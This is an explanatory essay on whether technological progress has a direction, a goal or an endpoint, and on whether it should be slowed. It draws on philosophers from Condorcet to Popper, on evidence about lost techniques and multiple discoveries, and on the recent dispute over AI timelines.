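# Whether technological progress has a direction or an endpoint, and whether it should be slowed

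## What direction, endpoint and pace mean

Technological progress is the growth, over generations, of what people can make and do. Philosophers, historians, economists and engineers have long disagreed about its course. Some think it heads toward a particular outcome, or that it would have developed in much the same way whatever people had chosen. Others expect it to level off, or to speed up until the future no longer resembles the past. There is also the practical question of whether people should deliberately slow it down, which became a live political dispute over artificial intelligence (AI) in 2026.

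The Marquis de Condorcet, writing during the French Revolution, believed that nature had joined truth, happiness and virtue inseparably. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Progress*, world wars, colonial conquest and environmental damage made such confidence in progress look naive, and philosophers who defend progress today mostly defend a more limited kind, which is possible and open-ended but neither global nor steady. Much of the disagreement about technology comes from people using "progress", "direction" and "inevitable" in several senses at once.

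### Growing capability and better lives

*What is progress?*, an essay on the Roots of Progress blog, distinguishes progress in capabilities, our ability to do whatever we decide on, from progress in outcomes, which is movement toward what is good. We can judge capabilities by looking at what people can do, but judging outcomes also requires a theory of value, and theories differ. The biologist David Graber, for example, valued a wild and healthy planet above human happiness. By that standard almost everything people build is a step backward, and facts about engineering would not settle a disagreement with him.

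The cigarette machine is an example of the first kind of progress without the second. James Bonsack patented it in 1881, when workers rolled cigarettes by hand. The U.S. Surgeon General's *A Historical Review of Efforts to Reduce Smoking in the United States* puts its output in the late 1880s at 40 times that of a skilled hand worker. The manufacturer James Buchanan Duke installed two of the machines in 1884 and within a decade had cut the cost of a cigarette to one-sixth of what it had been. Early machines made about 200 cigarettes a minute. Modern ones make up to 20,000, according to Proctor's *The history of the discovery of the cigarette–lung cancer link*.

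Jha (2020), in *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, estimates that smoking causes about one death for every million cigarettes smoked in the United States and Canada, and somewhat more in Britain. At one death per million, a modern machine running at full speed makes enough cigarettes to cause one eventual death every fifty minutes. The paper also puts the worldwide toll of smoking in the 20th century at 100 million deaths.

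Smokers' purchases are poor evidence that they benefited from cigarettes, because nicotine is addictive and Jha finds that the public still grossly underestimates the danger. Still, one bad product proves little about technology as a whole. The Roots of Progress holds only that capability leads to better outcomes on the whole and over the long term, and says that progress is neither automatic nor automatically good. The cigarette machine is consistent with that position, but it shows that, when the argument is about a single technology, we can't infer that people are better off just because the technology has advanced.

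### Four claims about direction

"Technology has a direction" can mean at least four things:

- Trend: some measure of capability rises over a long period.
- Retention: societies rarely lose techniques they already have.
- Convergence: separate societies arrive at the same techniques.
- Goal: the process tends toward an end, and that end helps to explain its course. Philosophers call explanation of this kind teleology.

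Each claim in this list can be true while the next is false, but people can easily mistake evidence for one as support for the next.

The world's stock of techniques can trend upward even while particular societies lose some of theirs. *Introducing the North Water* (Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow, 2018) describes such a loss among the Inughuit of northwest Greenland, whose ancestors had arrived with kayaks, large skin boats and dog sledges. Between the 17th and 19th centuries, a period that includes Europe's industrial revolution, the Inughuit lost contact with the rest of the world. When European explorers reached them in the 1810s, they had no bows, fishing spears or kayaks. About 16 migrants from Baffin Island arrived in the 1860s, and one of them later recalled teaching the Inughuit to build kayaks, spear salmon and shoot reindeer, which they had not been hunting. The loss was not total,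 since the migrants adopted the Inughuit sledge, which was better than their own.

Groups can forget what they know, but it is less clear why. Anthropologists use the term "ratchet effect" for the process in which traits pass from one generation to the next with little loss while people keep adding new ones. This knowledge is held by the group as a whole. *The origins of human cumulative culture* gives the example of a BaYaka population in Congo whose members between them knew 32 medicinal plants, though no individual knew them all. Splitting such a group into isolated parts may therefore destroy knowledge. It is uncertain whether a small population alone has that effect. Tasmania, cut off from mainland Australia, is often used as the standard example, but *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review of the archaeology which found that Tasmanians lost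 simple bone tools yet made more complex things, including canoes. In that paper's own experiment, people's paper planes improved over successive rounds when each person could learn from one predecessor, but not when they could learn from two or four.

Even if societies retain all their knowledge, they may not converge on the same technology. Before the ancestors of the Inughuit arrived, a people whom Inuit myths call the Tunit lived around the same Arctic waters from about 650 to 1300. Hastrup and colleagues describe them as excellent walrus hunters who had no dog sledges, bows or sea-going boats and did not hunt the large whales. The newcomers did hunt those whales. The Tunit had not developed the newcomers' equipment in six centuries there, and remembering everything they already knew would not have given it to them.

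Convergence does happen, though. *Let's go fishing* counts at least eleven regions of the world where people domesticated plants or animals independently. Local conditions determined much of the path each region followed. Many societies came to farm, but the crops, the animals and the order of events differed. Whether this counts as convergence depends on the level of detail, which any claim of convergence needs to include.

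Even strong convergence would not show that technology has a goal. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* summarises a parallel dispute in biology. Stephen Jay Gould held that if one could replay the "tape of life", it would never come out the same way twice. Simon Conway Morris replied that evolution does repeat itself, because living things face a limited set of problems with a limited number of engineering solutions. He compared evolution to a drop of water that follows the easiest path downhill to the ocean. Gravity and terrain are enough to explain where the drop goes, without supposing that it has a goal. Similarly, two peoples may both invent boats simply because both have water to cross and materials that float.

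A lasting trend can also arise without a goal. *Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans* recounts Gould's illustration of a drunkard who staggers at random along a pavement with a wall on one side. He drifts away from the wall because it blocks him on one side, even though no single step favours either direction. If a coin toss decides each step, his average distance from the wall is about 8 steps after 100 tosses and about 80 after 10,000. Biologists disagree about whether life became more complex in this way. Inventors, unlike the drunkard, do have purposes, but that does not mean technology as a whole has one.

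### Kinds of endpoint

People who expect technology to reach an endpoint may have a ceiling in mind, or a final state, or a break in the trend.

A ceiling is a level that a quantity cannot pass, though it may keep getting closer indefinitely. For example, the share of people who use the internet cannot exceed 100 percent. We can know that a ceiling exists without knowing where growth will level off. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off, to internet adoption and expected it to settle at around 72 percent. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, put the American figure at about 92 percent and still rising.

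Technology as a whole reaches a final state when nothing important remains to be added. The usual version is technological maturity, which means having nearly all the capabilities that physical law allows. One technology reaching its limit is no evidence that technology as a whole is near a final state, because another technology may replace it.

After a break, the old trend is no longer a useful guide, but change can continue and may be faster than before. The technological singularity is an endpoint of this kind, a predicted point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that human affairs cannot continue as before. The phrasing goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke in the 1950s of a point "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

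### Senses of "inevitable"

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that somebody makes a certain invention. The probability that it appears within ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, a little under 10 percent. Within five hundred years, it is above 99 percent. Someone who calls the invention inevitable is therefore almost certainly right if they mean eventually, but probably wrong if they mean soon.

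Saying that a technology is inevitable in a particular form is a stronger claim than saying that it is inevitable in some form. Farming, for example, arose in many places but took a different form in each. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, finds something similar in biology, where individual mutations are unpredictable but similar traits keep evolving in unrelated species over long periods. A forecaster can likewise be sure of an outcome without knowing how it will come about. The writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who in 1983 declared a singularity inevitable, thought the technical process leading to it was unpredictable and "not important".

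An outcome is contingent, rather than inevitable, if small changes in earlier events or choices would have altered it. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* notes that Gould used "contingency" both for unpredictable events and for outcomes that depend causally on what came before. Only causal dependence bears on whether choices matter, because an invention can surprise everyone and still have been inevitable.

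The debate about AI often confuses these senses. Much of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Fisher and Severini define as AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks. Superintelligence means an intellect far beyond that of the most gifted humans. Fisher and Severini distinguish a strong camp, which thinks AI is certain to transform society, from a weak camp, which thinks this is likely. Their example of the weak position is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who said the transformation depended on present trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence being feasible at all. He thought both conditions were probable but not guaranteed.

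### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the increase over a period divided by the level at the start of it. Growth is exponential when that rate stays constant. Take a quantity that stands at 100 and grows by 7 percent a year, and compare it with one that simply gains 7 units a year:

| Years elapsed | Growing 7% a year | Gaining 7 units a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 197 | 170 |
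| 20 | 387 | 240 |
| 30 | 761 | 310 |

Both gain 7 in the first year. In the thirtieth year the exponential quantity gains about 50, because the same 7 percent applies to a much larger base. Its doubling time is constant at ln 2 / ln 1.07, or a little over ten years.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, which need not be fast, although people often use "exponential" to mean "very fast". Something that grows by a tenth of a percent a year is growing exponentially, with a doubling time of almost 700 years. Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, and in proportional terms no moment on the curve is more dramatic than another. A growth formula reaches infinity on a particular date only if the percentage rate rises as the quantity grows, as it does in hyperbolic growth.

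Fisher and Severini offer a rough scheme for what sets the pace of technology as a whole, in which innovations compete with bottlenecks, the obstacles that hold up further work. If bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, technology stagnates. If the two grow at the same rate, technology develops steadily. If innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier and growth becomes self-reinforcing. Any of these conditions can be temporary. The scheme is more a way of sorting expectations than a theory, because nobody has a common unit for counting bottlenecks and innovations.

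### What slowing could change

In the example above, cutting growth from 7 to 3.5 percent stretches the doubling time to about twenty years. The quantity still reaches 800, but in about sixty years instead of thirty-one. If the course of technology is fixed, in the sense that the same things arrive in the same forms whatever people decide, then slowing it can likewise change only the dates. (If the dates were fixed too, nobody could slow anything.) If the course is open, slowing may also change which of several possible technologies people build, and what else is in place when a dangerous one arrives. Those changes could make outcomes better or worse.

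Mixed cases are likely. A capability could be bound to arrive eventually while its form remained open, and the years before its arrival would then be the time to influence that form. Fisher and Severini argue that governments and companies that consider AGI inevitable have a strong reason to race for it, so if it does become inevitable, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors thought it was. The arrival of AGI would then be poor evidence that its course had been fixed all along.

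Timing can matter even if the course of technological progress is fixed. Many who want slower AI development worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and see extra years as time to find protections. But delay also harms anyone who would have lived longer or better with the technology. The effect of timing can be large. In the United States, for example, cigarette consumption per person began to fall with the Surgeon General's report of 1964. Proctor argues that if the same decline had begun in 1954, when manufacturers launched their campaign against the science, it would have saved millions of lives.

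## Whether technological progress has a goal

Many writers have held that history, including technology, is heading toward something, and they need to explain what moves it there. Some point to earlier causes, such as the growth of knowledge. Others say that a future end draws history toward it, and only this kind of explanation is teleology in the strict sense. The explanations also differ in whether any event could show them to be wrong.

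### Nature's plan and the growth of knowledge

In *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, Condorcet saw no reason why the development of human faculties should be less predictable than natural events, which follow constant laws. He took seriously the objection that a mind can hold only so much, so the facts people already know must one day take up all its powers. He replied that people group a growing mass of facts under more general ones, and that better instruments, methods and language then let an ordinary person learn what once took the closest attention, even if human brains don't improve. In his view, the growth of knowledge creates a need for better methods and also supplies them.

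Condorcet saw progress as having a direction but no final state. In a note to the 2004 translation, *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, Keith Michael Baker explains that Condorcet's "perfectibility" usually means betterment, not arrival at perfection. Condorcet allowed that population might one day reach the limits of the food supply. By then, he thought, people would have fewer children because they would see their duty as making those who are born happy rather than bringing as many as possible into existence.

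In another extract from the same work, *Progress of the Human Mind*, Condorcet says that progress will vary in speed but never reverse, unless there is a general cataclysm or a change that takes away people's faculties and resources. A long decline without either would therefore refute him. His political forecasts have already fared badly. He believed Europeans would soon turn from tyrants into "generous champions" of the peoples of Africa and Asia, but over the next century European states conquered most of Africa. That failure doesn't refute his account of how knowledge accumulates, but it makes his inference that more knowledge leads to more justice look much weaker.

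Kant, in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), looked for a purpose in history that no individual need have in mind. He reasoned that a creature's natural capacities are destined to develop completely. Human reason takes far longer than one lifetime to develop, so it must do so in the species, over many generations. That requires a just civil constitution, which in turn requires lawful relations between states. Kant thought "unsocial sociability" drives people toward this end, because they want company but also want everything their own way. The resulting rivalry rouses them from laziness, much as competition for light makes trees in a forest grow straight. Eventually, he argued, the burdens of war force states into a league.

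Kant's opening premise is a biological claim that has not lasted. He thought a useless organ would contradict the idea that nature is purposive, while biologists since Darwin explain such organs, like the eyes of blind cave fish, as leftovers from ancestors that used them. But Kant also claimed less than his language suggests. He wrote that experience reveals "something, but very little" of nature's path, and he offered the plan as a guiding thread for arranging history, not to replace the work of empirical historians. On this reading, hardly any event could refute him, but no one can use his plan to forecast what people will invent.

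Technology is more central to Marx's argument in *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859). His productive forces are, roughly, the tools, skills and labour with which people make things. In his account, property relations at first help these forces grow. At some stage these relations become "fetters" on further growth, and an era of social revolution begins. Marx lists Asiatic, ancient, feudal and modern bourgeois production as epochs of progress. He says the bourgeois epoch is the last to rest on antagonism between classes, and that the "prehistory" of human society closes with it. He does not explain in this work why productive forces keep growing, though the whole argument depends on their growth.

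Marx adds that no social order ever perishes before it has developed all the productive forces for which it is sufficient. The Russian Revolution of 1917 is a difficulty for this claim, since it brought down capitalism in a mostly peasant country where it had barely begun. A defender could reply that Russian capitalism had no more room to grow, but that reply is empty if the only evidence for it is that capitalism fell. Marx himself rejected the idea of a single path for all societies. In a letter in the *Marx-Engels Correspondence 1877*, he complained that a critic had turned his sketch of Western Europe into a general path "imposed by fate upon every people". He claimed that if Russia was to become a capitalist nation, it would first have to turn many of its peasants into propertyless wage workers, and this conditional claim involves no goal.

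### Attraction toward an end

The American historian Henry Adams took the idea of a pull literally and tried to measure it. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), he compared the human mind to a comet falling toward the sun. He measured the mind's speed by world coal output, which had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He found a similar rate in the power of steamships. A passenger in 1905 could cross the ocean on a ship of 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough. He expected every American alive in 2000 to know how to control unlimited power.

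By 1909, in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, Adams had decided that a comet accelerates too slowly. By his reckoning the power at society's disposal had grown a thousandfold in the nineteenth century, or ten doublings. He now pictured nature as an enormous dynamo that induces a current of human thought, whatever people happen to wish. History passes through phases, and each phase lasts the square root of the number of years in the one before:

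| Phase | Length in years | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 90,000 | 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 | 1900 |
| Electric | 17.5 | 1917 |
| Ethereal | 4 | 1921 |

Thought would then reach the limit of its possibilities. Adams got a later date, about 2025, by assuming the mechanical phase lasted another hundred years.

The method fails even if its dates are right, because a law of history can't depend on the unit of time. The mechanical phase lasts 300 years, and the square root of 300 is about 17. Counted in months, the same phase lasts 3,600, and the square root is 60 months, or five years. The coal trend didn't last either. Ten more doublings after 1900 would have multiplied output about a thousandfold by 2000, but it rose less than tenfold. Adams did say that he was guessing "merely for the amusement of guessing", and he left it to physicists to find the right formula.

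Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, thought that evolution is drawn toward a final state of supreme consciousness and union, which he called the Omega Point. In *The Atomism of Spirit* (1941) he argued that matter grows more complex, from subatomic particles up to living cells, and that consciousness likewise evolves by becoming more unified. He explained the pull by dividing energy into two components. Tangential energy links things of equal complexity, such as one atom to another, while radial energy draws them toward greater complexity and consciousness. He presented his main book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, as a scientific treatise, but few commentators have accepted that description. The only way to measure radial energy is by the rise in complexity it is supposed to explain. A collapse in the complexity of life would count against his theory, but it is hard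 to think of any other observation that would.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil proposes a similar sequence that includes computers. He divides cosmic history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and finally a universe that "wakes up". Feedback drives the sequence, because the products of each stage help to create the next, and he calls the resulting pattern the law of accelerating returns. People could test this causal account on its own, but Fisher and Severini document that Kurzweil also describes the spread of order as the "purpose" of technological change and the Singularity as our "destiny", after which intelligence will "saturate" the universe.

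Kurzweil reasons that a civilisation that develops machines needs only a few more centuries before it starts filling the universe with intelligence. Astronomers have found no sign that any has done so, which ought to trouble him. He concludes that humans are probably alone, but someone less committed to his predicted sequence could equally conclude that civilisations do not usually complete it.

### The technium and the second law

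Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, attributed the tendency to technology itself rather than to the cosmos. In *What Technology Wants* (2010) he called the interconnected system of tools, software, institutions and culture the "technium". He uses "wants" to mean tendencies, as when we say a plant wants light. He thinks physical constraint, accumulated history and human choice together move the technium toward complexity, diversity, specialisation and several other things. The list is long enough that some item on it will nearly always be rising, so a fair test would require picking one in advance. If we picked diversity, for instance, cases where a single standard drives out many local designs would count against him.

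Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, claims support from physics. Its founders, including the physicist Guillaume Verdon, drew on the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter that receives energy from outside can settle into arrangements that absorb and dissipate it more effectively. They extended the idea to civilisations, arguing that the universe favours societies that capture more energy and use it more cleverly, and that people should help this process along.

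Adams had used thermodynamics to reach the opposite conclusion. *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History* (Burich, 1987) describes how he argued in 1910 that, because energy dissipates irreversibly, civilisation must decay along with the universe, and how he cited the disorder of his own time as evidence. Neither his conclusion nor the accelerationists' follows from the physics. The second law of thermodynamics rules out some processes, but it allows civilisations both to grow and to collapse. England's work concerns physical systems, and the accelerationists would need to show that it also applies to economies. Britain appears to be a counterexample, since its economy has grown since the mid-2000s while its overall energy use has fallen, although this is partly because it imports goods whose manufacture uses energy elsewhere. Even if there were a physical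 tendency toward greater energy use, that would not be a reason to promote it.

### Driven and passive trends

All these writers could point to something that had risen. In the 1990s, the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea distinguished two kinds of rise. In a driven trend, something biases change in one direction throughout the range. In a passive trend, the changes have no bias, and the average rises only because everything started close to a lower limit. The standard example of a passive trend is Gould's drunkard, who staggers at random beside a wall. His average distance from the wall after n steps is about √(2n/π), so a hundred times as many steps take him only ten times as far on average.

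Suppose a thousand such walkers take 10,000 steps each. About 9 percent of them will still be within ten steps of the wall, but the farthest will probably be more than 300 steps out, and an observer who watched only him might well think something was drawing him away. If 55 percent of steps lead outward instead, the average distance rises from about 80 steps to about 1,000, and even the nearest walker will probably be more than 600 steps out.

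McShea's test for a drive toward complexity is whether the minimum complexity rises along with the average. In living things the minimum has barely moved, since bacteria remain simple and abundant, so Gould took the growth of complexity to be mostly passive. Teilhard's evidence for a pull toward Omega is therefore roughly what we would expect if there were no pull.

For technology, whether the minimum has risen depends on what we count. People still make needles, rope and wooden spoons, so the simplest artefact is about as simple as it was thousands of years ago. Within a single product line, the minimum often rises quickly. The slowest new smartphone on sale today is far more capable than the best of twenty years ago. The minimum has also risen among whole societies, largely through trade, schooling and conquest. Even the people of North Sentinel Island, who reject almost all contact with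 outsiders, work iron salvaged from shipwrecks.

The test is also weaker here than in biology, because a new tool doesn't have to replace an old one. Spoons would survive even if every inventor were trying to make more complicated things. McShea also proposed comparing descendants with their ancestors, which suits technology better. Engineers mostly keep the changes that make a design work better than its predecessor, so in many lines of technology the trend is surely driven.

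But a driven trend doesn't need a goal. The bias in smartphones comes from millions of buyers and thousands of engineers who each want a slightly better phone, and none of them needs a view about where phones will end up. We can accept Kant's rivalry and Kurzweil's feedback as biases of this sort without accepting Kant's plan or Kurzweil's destiny.

### Whether technology goes backward

Single societies sometimes lose useful techniques, as the Inughuit lost the kayak, so the bias toward improvement is not strong enough everywhere to prevent such losses. Kelly makes the weaker claim that technologies almost never vanish from the world as a whole. The most disputed case of loss in a single society is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago.

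The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2004 that the island had too few people to keep its more difficult skills. In his model N learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. A typical learner falls short of that person by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are hard to copy. Learners also vary, by an amount β, so that a few do better than their model. The average change in skill per generation is

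Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

A larger population contains more lucky or gifted learners, and the next generation copies the best of them. Skill holds steady when N = exp(α/β − 0.577) and declines in any smaller group. That threshold is about 83 learners if α is 5 times β, 620 if it is 7 times, and 4,550 if it is 9 times. The last figure is slightly more than the roughly 4,000 people Henrich assumed Tasmania had. These ratios are only illustrations, since nobody has measured α and β for Tasmanian skills, but they show how the same island could keep improving easy techniques while losing hard ones.

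Dwight Read, also an anthropologist, objected in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for the way they lived. He argued that across hunter-gatherer societies, the length of the growing season and how often people move explain the complexity of their tools better than population size does. In 2016, Krist Vaesen and colleagues criticised the model itself. They found that population size has the predicted effect only under implausible conditions, such as learners being able to identify and copy the best practitioner, and that the predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence. Henrich's model also predicts that people lose the harder skills first, but the bone tools the Tasmanians gave up were simple.

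The cause of the loss remains uncertain, and Read's objection raises the possibility that the Tasmanians were not worse off without the tools they gave up. Even so, the objections do not show that technology never goes backward. Knowledge survives when enough people have a reason to use it and someone to learn it from, and either condition can fail.

### Popper's argument against predicting history

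Karl Popper attacked predictions of history's course in general, whether or not they involve a goal. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he gave the name "historicism" to the view that social science should discover patterns or laws from which it can predict history. His argument runs as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
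3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second premise rests on logic. Anyone who could predict the full content of a future theory would already have that theory, so it would not be a future theory. Popper held that the same applies to any scientific predictor, human or machine, and that none can predict its own future results.

The argument's conclusion is too broad. The argument applies only to features of the future that depend on what people discover, and some features may depend on this very little. It also concerns the content of discoveries, whereas a forecaster may only want to know their rate. Kant noticed that marriages result from free choices yet follow stable patterns in the annual tables of large countries. Similarly, someone could forecast that chips would keep improving at a certain pace without knowing any of the inventions that would make it happen.

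Popper did not deny this, and he allowed predictions that certain developments will occur under certain conditions. But he denied that a trend is a law. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it, and one that has held for centuries can change within a decade. Adams's coal trend is an example. A forecast of a trend is therefore only as good as the reasons for thinking that its conditions will continue, and future discoveries may change them. This undermines Condorcet's confidence that progress can't reverse, as well as any claim about destiny. A forecaster who states the conditions and attaches a probability can still accept Popper's argument.

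### Views of history in the dispute over AI

Fisher and Severini argue that people who disagree about the future of AI are largely continuing these arguments. They say three questions separate those who expect AI to transform society from those who doubt it: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how much history we should base predictions on, and whether technological progress will speed up, hold steady or stagnate. They think science cannot prove an answer to any of these. The sceptics also make assumptions about history. Modis fits S-curves to very different processes because he holds that growth under competition has natural limits. The systems theorist Graeme Snooks accuses Kurzweil of unscientific historicism, but his own solution is a better model of the same long stretch of history, which Popper would also have objected to.

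Fisher and Severini also criticize writers who disown Kurzweil. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, distances himself from the Singularity in *The Coming Wave*, but Fisher and Severini find that he sometimes treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself. They say he avoids giving the cosmos a purpose only by treating technology as a vast force with its own fate.

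Fisher and Severini make a subtler case against Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and instead used surveys of experts to conclude that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by mid-century. Fisher and Severini reply that the experts had probably absorbed the Singularity's view of history, so relying on surveys concealed the teleology instead of removing it. People who think the question is worth answering are also more likely to respond to such a survey. About 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences run by the survey's creators, and the response rate in the later survey was 31 percent.

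Those are good reasons to suspect that the sample leaned toward early dates, but they are not evidence of teleology. A respondent can extrapolate the speed of computers, perhaps badly, without thinking that history has a purpose. Fisher and Severini infer what the experts had absorbed but do not show how any of them reasoned. Bostrom's conclusion also included a date and a probability, so events can count for or against it, as they could against Adams's date of 1921.

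## Whether inventions appear once they become possible

The main evidence that technology follows its own course is that people often invent the same thing independently. These cases are called multiple discoveries, or multiples. If several inventors reach a result within a few years of each other, removing any one of them would apparently have changed little. More evidence comes from societies that developed similar techniques without contact with each other.

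### Lists of multiples

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list in 1922 of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor, although nobody can predict what it will be.

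In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing that multiples are the normal case and that discoveries made only once, which he called singletons, need a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post about his work, quotes his hypothesis that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished when he died in 1810. Other scientists then made them again. Merton also pointed to scientists' anxiety about priority, since people who hurry to publish evidently believe that somebody else is close to the same discovery. Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments.

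Hardly any evidence could refute the hypothesis. Once a discovery is published, others have little reason to make it again, so Merton could treat any discovery made only once as one that others would have made if it had not been published. Unpublished work like Cavendish's is a fairer test, but only a partial one, because we usually wouldn't know about a discovery that was neither published nor repeated.

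Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, stated that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the required knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. The need for attention considerably weakens the case that technology follows a fixed course. What investigators work on depends partly on what people need, fear and will pay for, so a society could have the knowledge and tools for an invention and still not look for it.

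In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley (2011) examined the most famous inventions of the past two centuries and found rival inventors for nearly all of them. He notes that six people developed the telescope independently in 1608 and 1609. He thinks inventors tend to arrive at the same inventions because they respond to the same demand, build on the same earlier work and face the same physical limits. If batteries suddenly become cheaper, for example, several people will think of making a portable version of something that used to need a plug.

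Most of the real singletons that Lemley found were accidents. Mould contaminated Alexander Fleming's bacteria and led him to penicillin, and Charles Goodyear learned how to toughen rubber after some was left on a stove. The main exception was the photocopier, which Chester Carlson invented on purpose, decades before anyone else developed anything similar.

### Aluminium and the telephone

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France, both in their early twenties, found the same way to extract aluminium from its oxide. Neither knew of the other's work, as Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) point out in *The future of AI is already written*. Aluminium is the most abundant metal in the Earth's crust, but it binds to oxygen so tightly that smelters cannot free it with carbon, as they do iron. An electric current can separate the two, but only in a liquid, and aluminium oxide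 melts at over 2,000 °C. Hall and Héroult dissolved the oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral that melts at about 1,000 °C, and passed a current through the solution. Hall made his first aluminium this way in February, and Héroult applied for a French patent in April.

The date fits the idea that inventions appear once they become possible. Chemists had made aluminium with electricity in 1854, but the current had to come from batteries and was far too expensive. Dynamos became practical in the 1870s. Hall and Héroult worked independently of each other, but they had much the same background knowledge, and both were influenced by the chemists who had made aluminium an interesting problem. Héroult had read a book on aluminium by Henri Sainte-Claire Deville, one of the chemists who made it in 1854. Hall's teacher had studied in Göttingen, where Friedrich Wöhler, who isolated aluminium in 1827,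 was a professor.

Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a telephone patent on 14 February 1876. Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat for a very similar device on the same day. A caveat was a notice that entitled an inventor to hear of any rival claim. The writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025), says Gray's lawyer filed a few hours after Bell's. Neither man had yet transmitted intelligible speech. Bell received his patent on 7 March and got his telephone to work three days later.

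Bell and Gray had both been trying to send several telegraph messages down one wire by using different musical tones, a problem telegraph companies were eager to spend money on. Bell also drew on an apparatus Hermann von Helmholtz had built to produce vowel sounds. Lemley thinks Bell's real contribution was to vary the strength of the current to follow the voice, and that Gray's receiver was better than Bell's.

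Bell and Gray may not have worked fully independently. Bell's first success used a transmitter with a wire dipped in liquid, much like the one in Gray's caveat. A patent examiner later swore that he had shown Bell the caveat, but Bell denied this, and the examiner had earlier sworn the opposite. Western Union, which owned the rights to Gray's invention, settled with Bell's company in 1879. In 1888 the Supreme Court upheld Bell's patent against other challengers by four votes to three. The dissenting justices thought a third man, Daniel Drawbaugh, had invented the telephone first.

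### The same invention, made independently

The number of multiples depends on how broadly we describe an invention. Lemley says that Edison did not invent the light bulb in any meaningful sense, because William Sawyer and Albon Man, among others, had already made incandescent lamps. John Howells and Ron Katznelson replied, in IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), that those lamps lasted only a few hours and Edison's about a hundred times as long. So the light bulb had many inventors, but fewer if we count only lamps worth buying. Howells and Katznelson go too far, though, in saying that Edison had no rival, since Joseph Swan patented an incandescent lamp in Britain in 1880.

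Howells and Katznelson make a stronger case about the aeroplane. Lemley describes Glenn Curtiss as the Wright brothers' competitor in a race to achieve powered flight. But the Wrights applied for their patent in March 1903, and Curtiss entered the field only in 1906, when he tried to sell them engines.

The integrated circuit, a whole electrical circuit in one piece of semiconductor, is a closer match. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce thought of it within months of each other. Kilby joined the parts of his circuit with fine gold wires, which someone had to attach by hand. Noyce planned to lay metal connections directly onto the surface, and only his version was a practical way to make chips by the million.

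A mathematical result raised similar doubts in 2026. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the famous Navier–Stokes problem, which its AI agents had found in 88 hours. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of a different theorem, that the speeds can become infinite with no outside force.

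Independence can also be a matter of degree. A mathematician who hears only that a certain approach is working has copied nothing, but now knows where to look and that the effort is likely to succeed, which may save months of work.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether they found the same weakness. The separate findings are good evidence that the discovery did not depend on either company alone. But even if the weakness was the same, the findings are much weaker evidence about what would have happened if neither company had been building such models, because both train their models on much the same published mathematics, with similar techniques and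 on a similar scale.

### Discoveries that nobody makes

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price pointed out that blind chance would also produce many multiples. He imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach up at random for one. Some apples will have several hands on them and others none. If the average apple gets μ hands, the share that gets exactly k hands is about

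μᵏe^(−μ)/k!,

which statisticians call the Poisson distribution. Here μ is 1, so 37 percent of the apples get no hand, 37 percent get one and 26 percent get two or more.

If the apples are possible discoveries and the hands are discoverers, 42 percent of the discoveries people made would be multiples. But people would also have missed more than a third of the possible ones, so a large share of multiples does not show that discoveries are inevitable.

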